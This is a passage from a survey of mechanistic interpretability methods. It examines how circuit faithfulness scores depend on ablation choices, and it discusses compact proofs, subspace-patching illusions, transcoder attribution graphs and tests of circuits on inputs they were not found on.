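The choice of test can also make different circuits score equally well. Researchers often choose a circuit's components and then leave all of their outgoing connections working. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with a stricter test that kept only the connections the search had selected. For the core found in all five conditions, accuracy was higher under the looser test than under the stricter one, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Under the looser test, a circuit that lacks most of what the task requires can seem to fit as well as a complete one.

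Two circuits can fit almost equally well even when they have very little in common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, on one of the smaller Llama models. The model's task was to complete a range of years. Two choices of settings for EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections, which shared only three. The circuits failed to give the model's answer on 20% and 19% of prompts respectively.

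The circuits varied with the prompts as well as the settings. When they resampled the prompts at random, the circuits overlapped by 56% on average across three models and three tasks. The overlap was about 80% with new data sets or paraphrased prompts. They note that this variation may reflect several equally good circuits, but that it may also reflect noise that more data would remove. They also suggest that the circuits may share a stable core even as the connections change, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying.

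### Three accounts of group multiplication

Two research teams disagreed about how the same kind of small network combines operations from a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. One rearrangement followed by another always has the same effect as some third, and researchers train the networks to take the first two and name the third. There are only 14,400 pairs, so anyone can check that a network gets the answers right.

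Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. There are several families of such matrices. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues noticed that each neuron's weights could be built from the entries of a single family. They concluded that the network turns its inputs into matrices, multiplies them and picks the rearrangement that best matches the product.

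In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same task and proposed that the network works by elimination, which became the coset account. They found that each neuron treats whole blocks of rearrangements, called cosets, alike. A typical neuron stays inactive if the combined rearrangement moves a certain object to a certain place. Otherwise it raises the scores of all the rearrangements that don't make that move. After many neurons have done this, the right answer has the highest score.

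In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained their own networks and found both teams' patterns in all of them. But they argued that neither account explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not said how the neurons multiply the matrices, and many sets of weights would fit the coset account, including some that give wrong answers.

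Wu and colleagues found a structure that produces both patterns. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, much as the symmetries of a tetrahedron shuffle its corners. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and when the network includes every pair, the neurons' combined contributions give the right answer the highest score.

This also solved the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another family of the same size. The first needs a set of only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the second needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

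Stander and colleagues supported the coset account by altering the network. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution destroyed the network's accuracy, while reversing both signs did no harm. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 53. The group formed by this kind of addition has no cosets of the kind the account needs, so the account cannot be true of these networks. The results followed the same pattern anyway, so the original results were not strong evidence for cosets.

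### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues then compared the accounts with a stricter test, the compact proof, which Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The researcher turns an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. For Wu and colleagues' networks, the program has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
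2. Calculate the smallest margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

If the margin is 10 and the possible difference is 4, the real network must give the right answer. If the possible difference is 12, the program guarantees nothing for that input, even if the network gets it right.

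The guarantee has to be valid whatever explanation the researcher supplies, so a false explanation can weaken it but never make it wrong. The proof must also be compact, meaning that the program runs faster than testing every input, which would give the exact accuracy without any explanation. An explanation saves time only if it identifies a real regularity. Under Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network has the same margin on every input, so running it once is enough for step 2.

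Wu and colleagues tried to use each account to guarantee a minimum accuracy for 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. The networks' average accuracy was 100% to the nearest percent, but the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%. They could not get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' account alone either. With their own account, Wu and colleagues guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every input.

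For roughly half the networks, however, their account also guaranteed nothing. They found that many of these networks lacked the structure the account describes, and some, for instance, were missing certain pairs of vectors. They therefore claim to understand only about half the networks.

A compact proof is a stricter test than a good fit because it covers every input, not just a sample. Anything the explanation leaves out also weakens the proof, since the program must allow for the worst case there. A faithfulness score can be high despite such gaps. The IOI circuit, for example, scored well with the MLPs left running, although the account doesn't cover what they do.

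The test also limits how much the accounts that pass it can differ. In these proofs, a strong guarantee requires the idealised network's weights to be close to the real ones. If two accounts of the same network both had strong guarantees, their idealised networks would therefore have to be close to each other. Someone could still describe nearly identical weights as two different algorithms, but they could not attribute the computation to entirely different neurons.

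But a weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an account. Wu and colleagues had to turn the coset account into a program themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The coset account also remains true of what it describes. A proof like this requires explaining nearly all of a network's weights, and the networks here had only one hidden layer.

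### Whether the simplest account should win

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits. This rule would favor XOR formula 1 over formula 3, which adds a check that makes no difference on ordinary inputs. It would not settle whether neuron P or neuron Q detects that both inputs are 0, because readings 1 and 3 are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity never singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Anyone who claims to have found a network's mechanism needs to choose between the explanations, although predicting or controlling the network may not require it.

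The simplest account can also be wrong, because networks often contain more than they need. Wang and colleagues' smaller IOI circuit, for example, fitted about as well as the full one but left out the backup heads. Preferring the smallest circuit can also mean picking one that generalises worse. In the largest Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found larger circuits with rarer words than with common words. The larger circuits were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while the smaller ones were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words.

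Simplicity is a better guide when there is evidence that training favours it. In the group networks, the networks most often learned the families of matrices that needed the fewest neurons. This is a good reason to expect a new network of the same kind to use one of those families. But the measure of simplicity matters, because the two four-by-four families would have tied if they were judged by the size of their matrices.

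With compact proofs, simplifying an explanation can make the verification program faster, but the guaranteed accuracy falls if the simpler explanation leaves out something the network relies on.

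## Whether intervening on the network settles the question

Many interpretations of the XOR network matched it on ordinary inputs, but an experimenter could rule some of them out by changing a single neuron. This ability to intervene is the best defence of mechanistic accounts. Interpretability researchers can set almost any activation to almost any value and see what happens, which nobody can do with a person's mind.

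Interventions help with premise 3 because accounts that predict all the same ordinary outputs may predict different results when a researcher changes one component. They also help with premise 1, since the score then depends on events inside the network as well as on its answers. But an intervention score still measures fit on a limited set of cases. It is strong evidence only if the change did what the researcher thinks it did and rival accounts predict a different result.

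### What to put in place of a component

The three kinds of ablation remove different information. Suppose a component outputs 11 when the first name in a sentence is the right answer and 9 when the second name is. Suppose also that any value near 10 causes later layers to predict that a name comes next.

| Method | Replacement | Output | What later layers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | That a name is due, and which one |
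| Mean ablation | The average over many prompts | 10 | Which name is due |
| Resample ablation | The value on another prompt | 9 or 11 | Which name is due, though they may receive the wrong one |

With mean or resample ablation, the components outside the circuit still supply whatever the prompts have in common, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. With zero ablation, it also has to predict that the next word is a name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task, so there is no single best circuit for a set of prompts.

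Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that programmers had compiled from a known algorithm. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection that carries it belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit works without the connection. Earlier researchers had tested search methods that used resampling, but they scored them against a list of the connections needed under zero ablation, so the methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the list of connections needed under resampling and had every method search for connections, all three methods they tested found the circuit perfectly.

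Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing accounts, argues for resampling. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no information that matters for the task, not that the network would work if the output were zero. Resampling tests this directly because it replaces the output with one the component produces on an unrelated input. An average may be a value the component never produces, like the 10 in the example, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

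### How the published scores moved

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same one. They differed in what they replaced, which values they used, whether they treated each position in the text separately, and whether they removed the circuit or everything else.

They then retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported recovered 87% of the model's performance. When they ablated whole heads, resampling gave lower scores than averaging. Ablating heads at every position in the text also gave lower scores than ablating them only at the positions outside the circuit. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%, which would mean that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

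Wang and colleagues described connections between heads at particular positions but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues tested the original claim most closely by ablating individual connections, and this gave the most awkward result, a median score well above 100%. The copying circuits in Pythia, by contrast, did worse when only the selected connections remained. A more precise test can therefore raise or lower a score, so a reader cannot correct for the method by subtracting a fixed amount.

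Wang and colleagues might have chosen different heads if they had used a different procedure, but this does not show that the 26 they chose are wrong.

### What a shared benchmark fixed

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, removes much of this freedom. It pairs every prompt with a fixed alternative prompt that supplies the replacement values, and it uses the same tasks and models for every method. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, one from school science tests.

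Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help the model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. MIB therefore has two scores. Both start from the ratio F defined earlier, measured for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them:

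- **CPR**, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of F against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **CMD**, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better.

If F were 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as if every circuit had matched the model exactly. CMD would be 0.2, because it counts overshooting as an error.

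Using a fixed procedure makes methods comparable but doesn't ensure that the procedure is the right one. All the CMD tests use replacement values from the paired prompts, and, as Mueller and colleagues expected, circuits found with the same kind of replacement scored better than circuits found with averages. They also trained a model to perform IOI with a known circuit, to check whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. A random ranking would place a true connection above a false one half the time.

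| Search method | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Ranking of true connections in the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Ablate each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Estimate the effects, using paired prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Estimate the effects, using averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Estimate the effects in several steps, using paired prompts | 0.03 | 0.81 |

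Ablating connections in turn had the best CMD in GPT-2 small but was worse than random at finding the known circuit. The method that used averages had a CMD about ten times that of its counterpart with paired prompts, yet found the known circuit slightly better. The CMD scores and the known-circuit scores come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that ablating connections in turn did badly partly because it was slow, so they could only run it on fewer examples. Even so, in these results a method's fit on GPT-2 small does not reliably predict whether it finds the right connections in a model whose circuit is known.

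MIB's other track scores methods for finding an algorithm's variables in a model's activations. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, methods that used non-linear functions improved substantially on earlier ones. The improvement is hard to interpret given Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because a more flexible map could score better even if the proposed variable were wrong.

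### Errors that cancel

An average score can be perfect even when the circuit is wrong on every prompt. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Both average 3, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average margin. On the individual prompts it recovers 300% and 60%, and averaging those percentages gives 180%.

Miller and colleagues found both problems in the IOI circuit. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave a much higher score than dividing one average by the other, as Wang and colleagues had done. Recovery also varied widely between prompts. The middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own margin is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches GPT-2 fairly well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

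An account can also match the network's outputs while leaving out two components whose effects cancel. Causal scrubbing is meant to expose such omissions by making every replacement that should be harmless if the account is correct.

In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers and is supposed to check whether the first or second is greater than 3. According to the account being tested, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results. A should then give the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. A researcher can therefore run the network on the first input and replace A's activation with the one from the second. The third number should not matter, so its value can come from any input. The method works backwards from the output and makes these swaps at every step, so a single run combines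 activations from many inputs. If performance drops, the account has left something out.

This is much stricter than ablating everything outside a circuit, because it also tests the account's claims about the components inside. The test is easy to pass if the only claim is that A matters, since that permits few swaps. The claim that A matters only through whether the first number exceeds 3 permits many more, and each swap could show that the claim is wrong.

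The test can still miss errors that cancel out. For example, a network's output might be the sum of three components that compute x, x and −x, while the account includes only the first. In the standard algorithm, all the ignored components that feed the same part of the network take their values from the same random input r. The output is then x + r − r = x, and the account passes. If the ignored components took their values from different inputs, r and s, the output would be x + r − s and the account would fail. Redwood Research also compares average performance before and after the swaps, so errors on different inputs can offset one another. It acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every incorrect account, because the test checks which inputs a component treats alike but not how the component represents them.

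### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains has no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
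- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a useless one. To estimate the effect of a useless connection, they added random paths to the circuit and removed parts of them.

The tests covered two circuits that programmers had built into small models and four that researchers had discovered. Among the discovered circuits, the induction circuit continues repeated sequences, the docstring circuit predicts variable names in Python documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

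| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by programmers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI and greater-than circuits, which failed every test, come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. But a circuit can fail these tests and still be largely right. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched GPT-2 better than random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. Both also contained unnecessary parts, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on the fit.

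The equivalence test is also an odd measure of agreement, because it counts how often the circuit does better or worse than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit whose margin was always 0.01 below the model's would fail, while one whose margin was 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the researchers fail to detect a problem, so having less data makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often those tests miss a real problem.

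They also found that, with resampled values, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than replacing every connection in the model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Large damage may therefore partly reflect a clash between the replacement values and the signals left in place, which is another reason for caution about the common check that removing a circuit destroys the behaviour.

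### A patch that opens an unused path

Researchers can also intervene on a single direction in a layer's activations, as they do with linear alignment maps. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect through a path the network does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The third unit carries x to the output. The first also contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

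Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A researcher swaps the direction that combines the first two units equally:

1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source.
2. The average of the first two units is 0.5 for the base and 2.5 for the source.
3. To raise the average by 2 along this direction, the swap adds 2 to both units, giving (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

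The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit, the only one that normally affects the output, has not changed. Swapping either of the other two units alone would have done nothing, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is 0 for both inputs. Swapping along the combined direction works because it uses the difference in the first unit to change the second, which then changes the output.

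Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small. They trained directions to carry the order of the two names in IOI sentences, which determines where the name movers attend. One direction was in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found contributes little to the task. The other was in the components' shared running total, just after that layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's margin, so a fall of more than 100% means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

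| What they swapped | Fall in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

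The MLP compresses 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything later. Removing the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. Swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the running total passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues had tested all the directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular names does not explain the difference.

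### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction may have a disconnected part.

They support this with the same toy network. The third unit is the correct direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the correct direction seems to fail the test. But swaps normally use a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the problem worse, but here it restores the full effect. The misleading direction also gives 5 once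 its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled, because both directions reduce to the only line along which activations can affect the output. So the test can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in the toy network, though this is weak evidence about an MLP with 768 outputs.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in the margin can be trivial in absolute terms. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin shrinks by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component matters if intervening on it removes nearly half of a large margin, even if that intervention alone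 rarely changes the answer.

Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In those experiments, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and that this is not an interesting account of how the model recalls facts.

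The two teams agree about much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, a direction in the running total changed the answer in about 70% of cases, and a direction in the MLP changed it in about 4%. The teams disagree about what to call a direction whose effect the rest of the layer normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two signals that offset each other, and that they have no definition of the true explanation. They consider offsetting signals unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. That is good evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned, whether or not one calls it an illusion.

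Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to handle such cases without settling the terminology. They use the effect of swapping the whole state as the reference, because that swap involves no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. This holds exactly in the toy network because it is linear. The misleading direction adds 4 to the output, the third unit adds 4, and the remaining direction subtracts 4, so the whole swap adds 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

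The usual training objective for these directions rewards larger effects, so it tends to select parts of this kind. On one movie-review task, a trained direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, training such directions to match the effect of the full replacement instead brought their effects close to it. The usual objective also produced effects at places inside the networks where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. How strongly a trained direction changes the answer therefore depends partly on the training objective.

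### Mattering and doing a particular job

Even an intervention with no such flaw may show only that a component matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this causal relevance from a causal role, the operation the component performs. An S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit is supposed to steer the name movers' attention away from "John". A head that lowered the score of "John" directly could have the same effect on the margin. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the name movers' attention changes, as Wang and colleagues did.

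Ablating a component can also give a misleading picture of its relevance, because the rest of the network responds to the change. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads make up for disabled name movers. Researchers call this self-repair. If a head normally adds 2 to the margin and its removal leads another head to add 1.5 more, the margin falls by only 0.5. That figure correctly describes the ablation's effect but greatly understates the head's normal contribution. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

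Disabling part of a network can exaggerate how much a behavior depends on that part. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing seems to disturb other regions that depend on input from the silenced one, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much singing requires that region itself. Ablating part of a language model may likewise disturb the remaining components, and some of them may then do a different job.

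Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component is supposed to do, then predicting where an intervention on it should have an effect, what should change and what should stay the same. If an S-inhibition head only steers attention, changing it should alter where the name movers attend but not which name they would copy from a given position. Testing several predictions like these can rule out more rival accounts than checking a single score for the final answer.

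### Matching outputs with a substitute

Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing raises the same problem for whole layers. Its researchers replace a language model's MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a small number of readable features. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the answer. The graph directly describes the model with transcoders, and it describes the original model only if both work in the same way.

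Training does not guarantee that a transcoder computes its outputs in the same way as the layer it replaces, because it rewards the transcoder for matching outputs with few active features. Suppose a layer removes the minus signs from two numbers, using a separate unit for each, and the pair (3, −2) is very common in the training data. The transcoder could use a single feature that activates on this pair and outputs (3, 2). This would match the layer's output with fewer active features than handling each number separately, but a graph built from the transcoder would show a memorised answer where the original model applies a general rule.

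For a single prompt, Anthropic's researchers also add a correction for the transcoders' errors and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The substitute's output then matches the model's by construction, so the match is not evidence for the graph. They therefore test graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether the later features and the answer change as predicted. In the example, changing the input to (4, −2) would expose the memorised answer, because the original layer would output (4, 2) and a feature for (3, −2) would not.

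## Circuits tested on inputs they were not found on

Testing a transcoder on (4, −2) can reveal that it has memorised (3, −2), but more tests on (3, −2) cannot. The same problem arises for circuits under premise 4, that the test cases represent everything the account is meant to cover. Researchers can check this premise by running a circuit on inputs they did not use to find it. How much they learn depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones.

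### Grades of independence

| What is new in the test | Example for the IOI circuit | Wrong accounts it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the same templates | Other names, places and objects | Circuits that fit chance features of the first sample |
| Templates | The same task in different wording | Circuits that depend on the original wording |
| Cases on which rival accounts disagree | A sentence in which both names occur twice | The rival that predicts the wrong result |
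| The kind of measurement | Where the name movers attend, instead of which name wins | Circuits that reach the right answer by another route |

Tests further down the table are usually stronger, but only because more wrong accounts would fail them. An extreme test can still be easy to pass. In *poking and editing the circuits*, a researcher pushed a component's activation far outside its normal range and checked whether candidate subcircuits still responded like the full network. Most passed, probably because the network's units level off at extreme values, so the test could not separate good candidates from bad.

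*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers typically analyse a circuit only on the prompt format they used to find it. But even prompts in that format can provide a demanding test if researchers choose the right ones.

### The prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong

GPT-2 small nearly always picks the right name in IOI sentences, so any circuit that does the task well will nearly always agree with it, whether or not it works in the same way. In a pool of 100,000 test prompts from the usual templates, Zhang and colleagues found only 884 that the model got wrong. A rule that always gave the right answer would have agreed with the model on 99.1% of the pool and reproduced none of its errors. They therefore measured two rates:

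- **Correct agreement:** of the prompts the model answers correctly, the share on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- **Error agreement:** of the prompts the model gets wrong, the share on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

The table shows both rates for the 26 heads and for circuits from three automated searches, with averages as the replacement values.

| IOI circuit | Faithfulness score F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
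|---|---|---|---|
| The published 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuits chose between two names, so random guessing would have reproduced about half of GPT-2's errors. All four circuits reproduced fewer because they usually gave the right name when GPT-2 gave the wrong one. This barely affects the faithfulness score, which compares average margins, because GPT-2 answers more than 99% of the prompts correctly. The three automated searches were designed to match GPT-2's whole output distribution rather than to find the correct answers, so their objective does not explain the result.

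The rarity of errors is probably not the only reason circuits match a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find a circuit for answering hard science questions in Gemma 2, a Google model. With 1% of the model's connections, that circuit still matched 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. For IOI, giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

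Narrow margins between answers explain little of the 26 heads' failure to match the model's errors. When two answers have almost the same score, a small difference between circuit and model can change which one scores higher, so Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had given by a similar margin. Among these pairs, the heads still matched 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

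In some other cases, small margins explain much more of a circuit's failure to match the model's errors. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers to the science questions, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with margins as small as those of the errors. It matched 54.9% of the errors, so it had trouble with small-margin answers whether or not they were correct.

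The docstring task is an exception to the overall pattern. In this task, a small transformer picks the next argument name from 14 candidates and is wrong 35% of the time. With averages as replacement values, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, which implies that it gave the model's answer on about 67% of all prompts. A circuit that researchers had found by hand did so on 62%, yet it had a much better F (1.017, compared with 0.651 for the EAP-IG circuit).

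### What the published circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the 26-head circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, and selected 63. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the additions raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1%. Correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

Larger circuits might reproduce more errors whichever parts they contain, so the researchers also tried random additions with a similar structure. These gave error agreement between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct agreement, gave 20.4%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on which heads they added. Part of it remained when the researchers used values from individual prompts as replacements. The additions then raised error agreement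 from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement rose too.

The added heads help explain why GPT-2 makes these mistakes. For example, GPT-2 wrongly completes "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The repaired circuit had newly reproduced such errors on 137 prompts. The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack", and this restored the right name on 107 of those prompts. When they held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. So the object influences the choice of name, partly by changing how the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers.

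If GPT-2 followed the repetition rule, the object would make no difference and the model would never make a mistake on these templates. The circuit can still be a reasonable account of how the model usually finds the right name, since its heads also take part in the errors. But it is a poor account of how the model chooses between the names, and a researcher would need to understand that choice to diagnose the model's failures.

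### A circuit that does the task better than the model

The published circuit also outperforms GPT-2 when the templates change. Wang and colleagues had tested the model, but not the circuit, on sentences that mention both names twice. Nainani and colleagues tested the model and the circuit on such sentences, for example "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". They also tried sentences that mention Mary three times.

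| Mentions of Mary | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

In the last two rows, the circuit output "Mary" almost every time. If it dropped every repeated name, it would have no name left to output in either row. If it dropped the most frequent name, it would output "John" in the last row.

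This happens because researchers keep the duplicate token heads working only at the second "John" and ablate them everywhere else, so the circuit cannot detect that "Mary" also occurs twice. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends mostly to "John". By choosing which positions to keep, researchers had in effect chosen which name the circuit would drop. Tests on the original sentences could not reveal this because only "John" occurs twice in them.

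Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The new circuits used all the heads from the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with it. The researchers present this as evidence that the circuit generalises well. That is fair as a claim about which heads matter, but the rule those heads are supposed to follow generalised much less well.

Researchers can search for the inputs on which a circuit and the full model differ most, instead of writing new templates. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* and found that the IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full models.

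### Pruning a network with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has thousands of connections, which makes any circuit hard to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, they trained an on-off switch for each node, such as a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, so that the model performed the task well with few active nodes. They replaced the value of each inactive node with its average. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

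One of these circuits passed a good independent test. It determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. According to Gao and colleagues, the model estimates the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A model that kept an exact count would not, so the result is strong evidence for averaging.

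The pruning method can go badly wrong, however. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes tests on two-layer models trained on simple stories. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. The researcher pruned only on prompts with one male and one female name, on which two rules give the same answer:

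- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On those prompts, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well enough on the original task. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.

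As a control, the researcher invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned the task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes. A circuit's size is therefore some evidence of whether the model learned the task, but 30 nodes is still few enough that a researcher might have believed it had.

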